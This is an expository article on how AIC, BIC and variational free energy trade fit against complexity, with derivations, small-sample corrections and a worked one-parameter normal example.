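# AIC, BIC and variational free energy: how fit is traded against complexity, and where the parameter count fails

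## What do AIC, BIC and variational free energy each score?

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its adjustable numbers, or parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and variational free energy are scores for choosing among several models of the same data. Each adds a misfit term, for how badly the model fits the data, to a complexity term, which rises with the model's flexibility. In AIC and BIC, the complexity term depends on the number of parameters. In variational free energy, it is a distance between the researcher's probability distributions over the parameters before and after seeing the data. Penny (2012), in *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy*, tested all three as ways of choosing between models of how brain regions influence one another.

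### Why fit alone cannot choose

In this section, $y$ is the data, $n$ is the number of data points, $\theta$ is a setting of the parameters and $k$ is the number of free parameters. The likelihood $p(y\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the data under that setting (for continuous data, the probability density). The best-fitting setting, $\hat\theta$, maximises the likelihood, and $\log p(y\mid\hat\theta)$ is the maximised log-likelihood. All logarithms are natural, so differences are in nats. A gain of 1 nat means the data are about 2.7 times as probable.

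Maximised log-likelihood alone is not enough to choose between a model and a larger one that contains it as a special case, because the larger model always fits at least as well. For example, every straight line is also a parabola with zero curvature, so the best parabola fits at least as well as the best line. With noisy data, the extra parameters nearly always raise the maximised likelihood. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, gave the choice of degree for a polynomial as a typical case and pointed out that maximum likelihood invariably leads to the highest degree available.

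A polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through any ten points at different positions. It then fits the noise along with any pattern, so its prediction for an eleventh point can be far off. This is overfitting, and the complexity term is there to counter it.

### Two scores that count parameters

AIC and BIC share a misfit term, minus the maximised log-likelihood, and differ only in what they add to it:

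$$\mathrm{AIC} = -\log p(y\mid\hat\theta) + k$$

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -\log p(y\mid\hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\log n$$

The model with the lower score is preferred. Hirotugu Akaike introduced AIC in a 1973 conference paper and published it formally in 1974. Schwarz introduced BIC in 1978 as an alternative. Akaike derived his term by estimating how well a fitted model will predict new data, while Schwarz derived his from a large-sample approximation to a Bayesian calculation.

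AIC's penalty per parameter is 1, whatever the sample size. BIC's is $\tfrac12\log n$, which exceeds 1 once there are at least eight observations. From that point, as Schwarz noted, BIC favours models with fewer parameters more strongly than AIC does. The difference grows with the sample size: BIC's penalty per parameter is 2.30 at a hundred observations and 4.61 at ten thousand.

AIC and BIC both use the model's best fit and its number of parameters, and BIC also uses the number of data points. Neither requires a prior, which specifies how plausible different parameter values were before seeing the data. Variational free energy does require one, so it takes more setup to define.

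### Prior, posterior and evidence

A Bayesian starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the parameters before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem turns it into the posterior, the distribution after seeing them:

$$p(\theta\mid y) = \frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}, \qquad p(y) = \int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The denominator $p(y)$, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the probability the model gives the data when averaged over the prior, rather than at the parameters that fit the data best. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls the negative logarithm of the evidence, $-\log p(y)$, the Bayes free energy. A low Bayes free energy means that the model and its prior together predicted the data well.

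BIC approximates this quantity if, as Watanabe states, the model is regular. In a regular model, different parameters always give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around the best parameters, is invertible. Models that don't meet this condition, including neural networks, are called singular, and the approximation fails for them in general.

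The last ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution $r$ is from another distribution $s$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,s) = \sum_\theta r(\theta)\log\frac{r(\theta)}{s(\theta)}$$

with an integral in place of the sum when $\theta$ is continuous. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a useful reading. Call $-\log s(\theta)$ the surprise of seeing $\theta$ for an observer who believes $s$; the divergence is then the average extra surprise that this observer suffers when the truth is $r$. Swapping $r$ and $s$ generally changes the answer, so the order matters.

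### The free energy of a model and the free energy of a guess

For most models of any size nobody can compute the evidence integral, or the posterior that depends on it. The variational approach is to choose a distribution $q(\theta)$ from some manageable family, such as the normal distributions, as a stand-in for the posterior. The variational free energy is the score of that choice:

$$F(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(y\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{misfit}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{complexity}}$$

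Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over parameters drawn from $q$. The misfit term is this average of the misfit, whereas AIC and BIC use the misfit at the single best parameter setting. The complexity term is the divergence from $q$ to the prior.

Bayes' theorem connects this to the evidence. Putting $p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta) = p(y)\,p(\theta\mid y)$ into the definition and collecting terms gives

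$$F(q) = -\log p(y) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid y)\big)$$

The divergence cannot be negative, so the variational free energy is never below the Bayes free energy. The two are equal exactly when $q$ is the true posterior, and the definition then splits the Bayes free energy into misfit and complexity. *Partition of the log model evidence into accuracy and complexity*, in The Book of Statistical Proofs, proves this identity line by line.

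A coin makes the distinction concrete. Suppose its probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.8, with prior probability one half each, and that one toss comes up heads. The evidence is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.65, so the Bayes free energy is $-\log 0.65 = 0.431$. That is one number, and nothing about $q$ enters into it. The variational free energy depends on how much probability $q$ puts on the 0.8 coin:

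| Choice of q | Probability on the 0.8 coin | Expected misfit | KL to prior | Variational free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, unchanged | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.000 | 0.458 |
| The posterior | 0.615 | 0.404 | 0.027 | 0.431 |
| Certainty | 1.000 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

Being certain that the coin is the 0.8 one gives the best fit but by far the worst score, because a single toss is too little evidence to move that far from the prior. Keeping the prior unchanged adds no complexity penalty, but the fit is a little worse than it could be. The posterior balances fit and complexity best, and its score equals the Bayes free energy.

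The complexity term is zero in the first row because $q$ is the unchanged prior. Similarly, if the data carry no information about a parameter, its posterior is the same as its prior, and it adds nothing to the complexity term as long as $q$ also keeps that prior. AIC and BIC, as Penny observes, instead give every parameter the same fixed penalty, whether or not the data inform it.

To compare two models by variational free energy, we find the best available $q$ for each and compare the resulting scores. The difference between the scores is the difference in Bayes free energy plus the difference in approximation error. If the family of $q$ approximates one model's posterior much better than the other's, the difference in approximation error can outweigh the difference in Bayes free energy.

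### One name, several quantities

Authors often drop the adjective and write "free energy" for whichever of these they need. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, uses "free energy" for minus the log evidence and "variational free energy" for the lowest value of $F(q)$ over distributions that treat two blocks of parameters as independent. Penny's paper uses "Free Energy", with capitals, for minus the variational free energy, which is a lower bound on the log evidence. The two usages therefore have opposite signs, and Penny's is a bound rather than the exact value. Levine, who needs both quantities in one survey, warns that they are not the same, since one is an upper bound on a negative log evidence and the other is a negative log evidence. *An introduction to thermodynamic integration and application to dynamic causal models* gives minus the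 log evidence its own symbol, which is probably the safest habit.

The flipped sign is standard in brain imaging, so *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* recommends the model with the highest free energy. Machine learning calls the flipped quantity the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. As *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* explains, minimising variational free energy is the same as maximising the ELBO. From here on, free energies carry the sign of the formulas above, so lower is better.

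AIC and BIC have the same problem in a milder form. Akaike multiplied everything by two, and most software and applied work still does. *Forgetting phenomena in the Iowa Gambling Task*, on models of how people make decisions, reports AIC and BIC in that doubled form next to a free energy. Schwarz and Penny used neither the factor of two nor the minus sign. With $L$ for the maximised likelihood, the versions in circulation are these:

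| Version | AIC | BIC | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half scale, used from here on | −log L + k | −log L + (k/2) log n | lower |
| Schwarz, Penny | log L − k | log L − (k/2) log n | higher |
| Doubled scale | −2 log L + 2k | −2 log L + k log n | lower |

The choice of scale changes the margin between models but never which model scores best. A reader has to halve a doubled BIC before comparing it with a free energy in nats. On the half scale, BIC directly estimates the Bayes free energy, so no conversion is needed.

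### One parameter and a hundred observations

All the comparisons below use the same small example of $n = 100$ independent observations, with average $\bar y = 0.2$, from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is known to be 1. Model M0 fixes the mean at 0 and has no free parameters. Model M1 fits the mean $\mu$ as a free parameter, so $k = 1$. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log Bayes factor* works through the same two models in general form, with a normal prior on the free mean.

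The log-likelihood of a mean $\mu$ is

$$\log p(y\mid\mu) = -\frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)^2 - \frac{n}{2}(\bar y-\mu)^2$$

Only the last term involves $\mu$. It is zero for M1, which sets $\hat\mu = 0.2$, but it lowers M0's log-likelihood by $\tfrac{100}{2}\times 0.2^2 = 2.00$ nats because M0 fixes $\mu = 0$. The other two terms are the same for both models and cancel, so the individual observations do not affect the comparison beyond their mean. M1's log-likelihood is therefore 2.00 nats higher, which makes the data about 7.4 times as probable under its best fit as under M0.

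M0 has nothing to fit, so its complexity term is zero in every one of the scores, and its AIC, BIC and free energy are all the same number. Everything turns on the charge for M1's single parameter:

| M1's score minus M0's | Misfit | Complexity | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | −2.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | M1 |
| BIC | −2.00 | +2.30 | +0.30 | M0 |

Neither free energy has a value for M1 yet, since M1 does not yet have a prior.

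The example is deliberately borderline. The standard error of the average is 0.1, so the observed 0.2 is two standard errors from zero, about where a conventional test at the 5% level starts to reject M0. If the average had been 0.1, the gain would have been 0.5 nats and M0 would have scored better on both AIC and BIC. At 0.3, the gain would have been 4.50 nats and M1 would have scored better on both. The two criteria disagree only when the average is between roughly 0.14 and 0.21 in size.

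Within that band, though, AIC and BIC disagree. For the same data and likelihood, AIC penalizes the extra parameter by 1 nat and BIC by 2.30. The gap would widen with more data, because only BIC's penalty grows with $n$. The definitions alone don't explain why the penalties differ.

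## Why does AIC charge one unit per parameter?

AIC penalizes each parameter by 1 nat to correct a bias. A fitted model gives a higher probability to the data used to fit it than it gives, on average, to new data from the same source. Akaike showed that, for a large sample and a model close to the truth, the average gap in log probability is $k$ nats, where $k$ is the number of parameters, whatever role they play in the model.

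### Scoring a model on fresh data

Suppose an unknown distribution $g$ produced the data $y$ and will produce a second data set $z$ of the same size, independent of the first. A researcher fits the model to $y$, which gives $\hat\theta$, and uses the fitted model to predict $z$. The KL divergence from the truth to the fitted model is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat\theta)\big) = \mathbb{E}_z[\log g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z\mid\hat\theta)]$$

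Nobody knows $g$, but the term $\mathbb{E}_z[\log g(z)]$ is the same for every model, so ranking models by their divergence from the truth is the same as ranking them by $\mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z\mid\hat\theta)]$, the expected log-likelihood of new data. *The Akaike information criterion* (Cavanaugh and Neath, 2019) interprets the negative of this quantity, averaged over the data sets $y$ that the researcher might have had, as a prediction error. It measures how badly the fitted model predicts new data on average. AIC estimates this error.

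The researcher has only $y$, so the obvious estimate is the maximised log-likelihood $\log p(y\mid\hat\theta)$. This estimate is too high on average because it uses the same data both to set the parameters and to judge them, as Kitagawa (2025) explains in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*.

### Half from training, half from testing

Let $\theta^*$ be the best parameters the model has, meaning those that give fresh data the highest expected log-likelihood. The estimate $\hat\theta$ misses $\theta^*$ by some amount, because it comes from a finite sample. Kitagawa splits the gap between the training score and the test score into parts by passing through $\theta^*$:

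$$\begin{aligned}\log p(y\mid\hat\theta) - \mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z\mid\hat\theta)] = {}&\underbrace{\log p(y\mid\hat\theta)-\log p(y\mid\theta^*)}_{\text{training gain}}\\ &+ \underbrace{\log p(y\mid\theta^*)-\mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z\mid\theta^*)]}_{\text{sampling luck}}\\ &+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z\mid\theta^*)]-\mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z\mid\hat\theta)]}_{\text{test loss}}\end{aligned}$$

Sampling luck averages to zero because $\theta^*$ does not depend on $y$. The training gain is never negative, because $\hat\theta$ fits $y$ at least as well as any other setting. The test loss is also never negative, because no setting fits fresh data better than $\theta^*$.

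A second-order Taylor expansion gives the size of both. The log-likelihood of $y$ has zero slope at its peak $\hat\theta$, and the expected log-likelihood of $z$ has zero slope at its peak $\theta^*$, so the first-order terms vanish and only the curvature matters. Write $J$ for the curvature of the expected log-likelihood per data point. With enough data the two curvatures agree, and

$$\text{training gain} \approx \text{test loss} \approx \frac{n}{2}(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top J\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$$

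If the model contains the truth, then in large samples $\hat\theta$ scatters around $\theta^*$ in a normal distribution with covariance $J^{-1}/n$. Measured in units of that scatter, $n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top J(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ is a sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables. Each has an average of 1, so the sum averages $k$, and the training gain and the test loss average $k/2$ apiece:

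$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log p(y\mid\hat\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_y\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p(z\mid\hat\theta)\big] \approx \frac{k}{2} + 0 + \frac{k}{2} = k$$

Subtracting $k$ from the maximised log-likelihood removes the bias, and changing the sign gives AIC.

The scaling step makes the penalty the same for every parameter. Where the log-likelihood curves more sharply, a given error in the parameter lowers the log-likelihood more, but the data also determine that parameter more precisely. These two effects cancel, so each parameter adds half a nat of training gain and half a nat of test loss.

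Chen, Bu and Wornell (2023), in *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, derive the gap per data point as $k/n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Summed over all $n$ data points, the gap is $k$, so $n$ does not appear in AIC's complexity term.

This argument uses no prior. The parameters $\theta^*$ are fixed and unknown, and the estimate $\hat\theta$ varies only because samples differ. Akaike later published a separate Bayesian justification of AIC.

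### The one-parameter example again

The log-likelihood is exactly quadratic for model M1 from the earlier example, which fits the mean of 100 normal observations with known standard deviation 1, so no approximation is needed. If the true mean is $\mu_0$, the training gain and the test loss both equal $50(\bar y-\mu_0)^2$. The average $\bar y$ has variance $1/100$, so each is 0.5 nats on average, and their sum is exactly AIC's penalty of 1, as it would be at any sample size.

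That is an average over samples, though, and a single sample can be far from it. Suppose the true mean were 0. With the observed $\bar y = 0.2$, M1 would fit the sample 2.00 nats better than M0 but predict new data 2.00 nats worse. The right correction for this sample would therefore be 4 nats, ignoring sampling luck, which is the same for both models here. AIC would subtract only 1 and select M1.

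The example also shows that predicting well is different from finding the true model. M0 fixes the mean at 0, so it loses $50\mu_0^2$ nats on fresh data. M1 loses 0.5 nats on average from estimating the mean. M1 therefore predicts better only if the true mean is more than 0.1 from zero. If the true mean were 0.05, M0 would be false but would still predict better on average, because it would lose 0.125 nats while M1 would lose 0.5.

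### Where the assumptions enter

The Taylor expansion requires $\hat\theta$ to be close to $\theta^*$, so the argument assumes that $n$ is large while $k$ stays fixed. The expansion also requires $\theta^*$ to be unique.

The covariance $J^{-1}/n$ exists only if $J$ is invertible. If the model contains the true distribution, $J$ is the Fisher information matrix, and any regular model has an invertible $J$ and a single $\theta^*$. In a direction where the curvature is zero, the data do not constrain the parameter and the quadratic approximation no longer applies. Tavakoli, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Single Molecule Data Analysis*, give parameters that the data cannot identify as one cause. Neural networks have many such parameters.

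The derivation also assumes a smooth log-likelihood. Kitagawa tested AIC on the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, so its log-likelihood has a kink at every data point and the expansion is not strictly valid. The parameter count was still a fairly good approximation when he fitted a Laplace model to Laplace data.

The assumption that the model contains the truth is the hardest to accept, since any list of candidates will include some that are too simple. De Leeuw (2011), in a commentary with the same title as Akaike's 1973 paper, *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, writes that Akaike concentrated on models that are "not too false", whose distance from the truth is comparable to the estimation error. That covers the cases where the penalty matters. A badly wrong model fits worse than a good one by an amount that grows in proportion to $n$,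 so an error of a nat or two in its complexity term will not get it selected.

Cavanaugh and Neath add a result they find somewhat surprising. The derivation of AIC assumes that the candidate models contain the truth, but even when the truth is too complex for any of them to contain, AIC still selects the candidate that predicts best as the sample grows.

### Takeuchi's criterion for models that are wrong

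In 1976 Kei Takeuchi worked out the charge without assuming that the model contains the truth. The score of a data point is the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. Let $I$ be the covariance matrix of the score at $\theta^*$. In a model that contains the truth, $I$ and $J$ are equal. In general they differ, and $\hat\theta$ scatters with covariance $J^{-1}IJ^{-1}/n$. Putting this into the quadratic formula makes the training gain and the test loss $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$ each, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is the Takeuchi information criterion:

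$$\mathrm{TIC} = -\log p(y\mid\hat\theta) + \mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$$

If $I = J$, the trace is that of the $k\times k$ identity matrix, which is $k$, so TIC becomes AIC. In M1, $I$ and $J$ can differ. The score of an observation is $y_i-\mu$, so $I$ is the true variance of the data, while $J$ is 1 because the model fixes the variance at 1. If the true variance were 2, the variance of the fitted mean would be twice what the model implies, and the correct penalty for the one parameter would be 2 nats.

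Computing the trace requires knowing the truth, or estimating it. Kitagawa took a normal model with unknown mean and variance, so $k=2$, and fitted it to simulated data. For this model, the trace depends on the fourth moment of the data, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. It is 2 for normal data and 3.5 for Laplace data, whose heavy tails make the fitted variance less stable. AIC's charge is 2 in every column:

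| Data and quantity | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data: actual gap | 2.27 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Normal data: trace estimated from the sample | 1.88 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Laplace data: actual gap | 3.87 | 3.57 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Laplace data: trace estimated from the sample | 2.59 | 3.17 | 3.40 | 3.47 |

On Laplace data, AIC's penalty is too small by more than 1.5 nats at every sample size. Using the estimated trace instead reduces the shortfall, but by less than a third at $n=25$. On normal data, the estimated trace does worse than the parameter count. The trace is hard to estimate because it depends on the fourth moment, and a few extreme observations dominate the estimate of that moment. In units where the data have variance 1, the Laplace distribution's fourth moment is 6, but the estimates from 25 observations averaged 5.31 with a standard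 deviation of about 8.7.

The shortfall in AIC's penalty would not matter much here with more data. When the data follow a Laplace distribution, the closest normal distribution has an expected log-likelihood about 0.072 nats per observation lower than the Laplace. The total difference is 7.2 nats at $n=100$ and 116 at $n=1{,}600$, but only 1.8 at $n=25$, slightly less than the shortfall.

The trace is harder still to estimate in larger models. It involves two $k\times k$ matrices, and the time needed to invert one of them grows as the cube of $k$. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2022) warns that the result fluctuates strongly when $J$ has eigenvalues near zero, because inverting the matrix magnifies small errors in them. For large networks the full inversion is impractical, and *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate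 Shift* (2026) approximates the trace from the diagonals of the two matrices alone. AIC's count is in effect an estimate of the same trace with some bias and no variance, which may explain why, as *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning* (2020) remarks, few people use TIC.

### The correction for small samples

AIC also undercharges when the model is right but $n$ is not much larger than $k$. For linear regression with normal noise of unknown variance, the gap has an exact formula, and using it in place of $k$ gives the corrected criterion AICc. Soch (2022), in *Corrected Akaike information criterion*, states it on the doubled scale. On the half scale it is

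$$\mathrm{AICc} = \mathrm{AIC} + \frac{k(k+1)}{n-k-1} = -\log p(y\mid\hat\theta) + \frac{kn}{n-k-1}$$

With $k=10$ parameters and $n=30$ observations, the small-sample correction is $110/19 \approx 5.8$ nats, which raises the total penalty from 10 to 15.8 nats. With 300 observations, the correction is 0.4 nats.

DelSole and Tippett (2021), in *Correcting the corrected AIC*, go through the calculation. Let the regression have $M$ coefficients, including the intercept, so that $k = M+1$ once the noise variance $\sigma^2$ counts as a parameter. The fitted variance $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared residual, which makes the squared-error part of the training misfit exactly $n/2$. On fresh data the expected sum of squared errors is $(n+M)\sigma^2$, where $n\sigma^2$ is noise and $M\sigma^2$ comes from errors in the coefficients. The test misfit divides this sum by $2\hat\sigma^2$. But $\hat\sigma^2$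 tends to be too small, because the fit has absorbed some of the noise, and the average of $1/\hat\sigma^2$ is $n/(n-M-2)$ times $1/\sigma^2$. The gap is therefore

$$\frac{n(n+M)}{2(n-M-2)} - \frac{n}{2} = \frac{n(M+1)}{n-M-2} = \frac{kn}{n-k-1}$$

The extra penalty therefore comes mostly from underestimating the noise variance. M1 assumes a known noise variance, so its penalty of 1 needs no correction even at $n=10$.

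DelSole and Tippett also simulated 10,000 data sets of ten observations each from a regression with three nonzero coefficients, and used each criterion to choose among models with one to seven coefficients. AIC selected a model with too many coefficients 67% of the time, and in half of those cases it selected the largest model. AICc selected a model with too many coefficients 3% of the time. The largest model has eight parameters, counting the variance, and its penalty is 8 nats under AIC and 80 nats under AICc.

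AICc implicitly assumes that the new data have the same predictor values as the old. This holds when someone repeats a designed experiment exactly, but in most prediction problems the predictor values are new too. *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) points out that AIC and TIC implicitly make the same assumption. DelSole and Tippett derive a version of AICc for normally distributed random predictors, which adds 3.5 nats to AICc's penalty when $k=10$ and $n=30$.

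### Leaving out one observation at a time

Holding data back is a more direct way to estimate prediction error. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the researcher removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, records the log probability the fitted model gives the removed observation, and repeats this for each of the $n$ observations. The sum of the recorded values estimates the log-likelihood of fresh data without an expansion or a parameter count.

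Stone (1977) showed in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion* that in large samples this sum approaches the maximised log-likelihood minus $k$, provided the model contains the true distribution. Removing an observation with score $s_i$ at $\hat\theta$ shifts the estimate by about $-J^{-1}s_i/n$, away from the values that suited that observation, so its log probability falls by about $s_i^\top J^{-1}s_i/n$. Adding these losses over all observations gives an estimate of $\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$, which is Takeuchi's penalty. It reduces to $k$ only if the model contains the true distribution.

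Stone called his own argument heuristic. Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, gave explicit conditions under which cross-validation and TIC agree, and noted that cross-validation generally requires $n$ fits while TIC requires only one. AIC also needs only one fit, and it does not require the trace. De Leeuw thinks this convenience helped AIC spread faster than cross-validation, since existing software already computed the maximised likelihood. He still considers cross-validation by far the most natural justification for AIC.

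For M1, the agreement is already close at 100 observations. Leaving out an observation multiplies its distance from the fitted mean by $100/99$. If the sample variance is 1, the total misfit rises by 1.005 nats, close to AIC's penalty of 1. If the sample variance is 2, it rises by 2.01 nats, close to Takeuchi's penalty of 2, while AIC's penalty is still 1.

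## Why does BIC charge half the log of the sample size?

BIC's penalty grows with the sample size because BIC approximates the Bayes free energy, which is the negative log of the evidence. The evidence averages the likelihood over the whole prior, and less of the prior fits the data well as they accumulate. The width of the well-fitting region along each parameter shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so each parameter adds $-\log(1/\sqrt n) = \tfrac12\log n$ to the penalty.

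### From the evidence to BIC

The derivation uses Laplace's method, which replaces a sharply peaked integrand with a normal curve of the same height and curvature. Raftery (1995) works through it for $n$ independent observations and a regular model. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic:

$$\log p(y\mid\theta) \approx \log p(y\mid\hat\theta) - \frac{n}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top J\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

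Here $J$ is again the curvature per data point. When $n$ is large, only parameters close to $\hat\theta$ contribute much to the evidence integral. The prior density hardly changes over such a small region, so its value at the peak, $p(\hat\theta)$, comes outside the integral. The rest is the integral of a normal curve:

$$p(y) \approx p(y\mid\hat\theta)\,p(\hat\theta)\int e^{-\frac{n}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top J(\theta-\hat\theta)}\,d\theta = p(y\mid\hat\theta)\,p(\hat\theta)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{k/2}|J|^{-1/2}$$

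where $|J|$ is the determinant of $J$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log p(y) \approx \underbrace{-\log p(y\mid\hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\log n}_{\text{BIC}}\;\underbrace{-\log p(\hat\theta) - \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac12\log|J|}_{\text{dropped}}$$

The misfit grows in proportion to $n$ and the penalty in proportion to $\log n$, while the last three terms approach a constant, so Schwarz dropped them. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) gives conditions under which the dropped terms stay bounded: the prior density is continuous and positive near the value the estimate approaches, and the curvature per observation converges to a finite, positive-definite matrix. Singular models can violate the second condition because the determinant of that matrix can be zero.

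Schwarz's proof covers independent observations from an exponential family, a class that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, with models that are linear subspaces of its parameter space. The argument above applies much more widely, but nobody had published a precise general theorem when Kass and Raftery (1995) reviewed the field in *Bayes Factors*. Their rough feeling was that fewer than $5k$ observations is worrying for Laplace's method and more than $20k$ is enough for most familiar problems.

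### The charge as lost volume

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) derives BIC from the width of the prior. Suppose the prior has width $\Lambda$ for each parameter, and one observation determines a parameter to within about $\sigma$. After $n$ observations the plausible range is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ wide, a fraction $\sigma/(\Lambda\sqrt n)$ of the prior's width. With $k$ parameters the fractions multiply, so the plausible fraction of the prior's volume shrinks as $n^{-k/2}$. If $\Lambda$ is about equal to $\sigma$, minus the log of that fraction is about $\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$, which is BIC's penalty.

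If M1's mean in the running example has a normal prior with average 0 and standard deviation 1, then after 100 observations its posterior standard deviation is just under 0.1, about a tenth of the prior's. The log of that tenfold narrowing is $\log 10 = 2.30$, which equals BIC's penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 100$.

In AIC's derivation, the growing curvature of the log-likelihood cancels the shrinking error. Nothing cancels the shrinkage here, because the prior keeps its width.

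Prediction also explains the logarithm. Kass and Raftery point out that the log evidence is a running forecast score, because the probability of the whole data set is the probability of the first observation, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Minus the log evidence is therefore the total loss of a forecaster who predicts each observation from the earlier ones. Under M1 with the prior above, a forecaster who has seen $m$ observations loses on average $\tfrac12\log\frac{m+2}{m+1}$ nats more on the next one than somebody who knows the true mean. For large $m$ that is about $1/(2m)$. Over 100 observations these losses sum to $\tfrac12\log 101 = 2.31$ nats. AIC's half-nat test loss covers only a forecaster who already has all $n$ observations and then predicts $n$ more, losing an extra $1/(2n)$ nats on each. BIC's penalty also includes the larger losses on the early forecasts.

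### What the dropped terms cost

For M1 the evidence integral has an exact answer, so the approximation can be checked. If the prior on the mean is normal with average 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, the difference in Bayes free energy is

$$F_{\mathrm{M1}} - F_{\mathrm{M0}} = \frac12\log(1+100\tau^2) - 2.00\times\frac{100\tau^2}{1+100\tau^2}$$

BIC puts the difference at +0.30 whatever the prior. The exact difference depends on the prior a great deal:

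| Prior standard deviation | Dropped terms | BIC plus dropped terms | Exact difference | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.65 | M1 |
| 0.5 | −0.61 | −0.31 | −0.29 | M1 |
| 1 | +0.02 | +0.32 | +0.33 | M0 |
| 10 | +2.30 | +2.61 | +2.61 | M0 |
| 1,000 | +6.91 | +7.21 | +7.21 | M0 |

BIC is almost exactly right when the prior has a standard deviation of 1 (variance 1), but at a standard deviation of 10 (variance 100) it is off by 2.30 nats, as much as its whole penalty for the parameter. Restoring the dropped terms removes nearly all of the error except in the first row, where the prior is as narrow as the likelihood and so can't be treated as constant near the peak.

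The ratio of two models' evidences is the Bayes factor, and its logarithm is the difference in Bayes free energy. The data favour M0 by a factor of 1.39 under the prior with variance 1 and by 13.5 under the prior with variance 100. On Raftery's scale, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one between 3 and 20 is positive. Harold Jeffreys, who worked out approximations of this kind in the 1930s, thought an error of up to a factor of 3 would seldom matter. BIC's error is well within that tolerance for the first prior but well outside it for the second.

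More data would not remove the discrepancy. Raftery notes that BIC's error generally does not vanish even with infinite data, and only becomes small relative to the log evidence, which keeps growing. For a normal mean with unknown variance, *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) shows that BIC's Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is about $\sqrt2$ times the one under a particular "least favorable" prior, a gap of 0.35 nats at any sample size. A constant error like this matters when the models are nearly tied, and it can add up across parameters. Kass and Raftery warn that BIC can be very poor when the models differ by many parameters and the prior is far from the one that suits BIC, and they cite an example with 115. If each of those parameters were off by 2.30 nats, the total error would be 265 nats.

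Jeffreys's approximation keeps the prior density at the estimate instead of dropping it. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, compared his approximation with fully computed Bayes factors for 704 published t-tests, using the same prior for both. The error exceeded a factor of 3 only in very small samples. They also give a shortcut in which the Bayes factor in favour of the null is about $3p\sqrt n$ when the prior is worth one observation and the p-value is below 0.10. In the running example the average lies two standard errors from zero, so $p = 0.046$ and the shortcut gives 1.37. The exact value is 1.39.

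The $\sqrt n$ in that shortcut is BIC's penalty in another form, and it explains why BIC and significance tests disagree more as the sample grows. By Raftery's calculation, BIC favours an extra parameter only if its estimate is more than $\sqrt{\log n}$ standard errors from zero. This threshold rises from 2.15 at 100 observations to 3.39 at 100,000, where a p-value of 0.001 slightly favours the null.

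### Why a vague prior favours the smaller model

A researcher who knows little about a parameter can choose a very wide prior to avoid influencing the estimate of the mean, but the prior's width will still affect the comparison between models. The posterior average is 0.198 when the prior standard deviation is 1 and 0.200 when it is 10. However, each tenfold widening of the prior adds another 2.30 nats to M1's score, without limit (see the last rows of the table).

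A wide prior places most of its probability on means that the data rule out, leaving little near 0.2. M1's evidence is the likelihood averaged over that prior, so most of the weight goes to means that fit terribly. M0 has no prior to widen, so its evidence stays the same. With a wide enough prior, M0 has the higher evidence for almost any data. If the data had averaged 0.5, five standard errors from zero, M1 would have fitted 12.5 nats better, but M0 would still have had the higher evidence if the prior standard deviation exceeded about 27,000.

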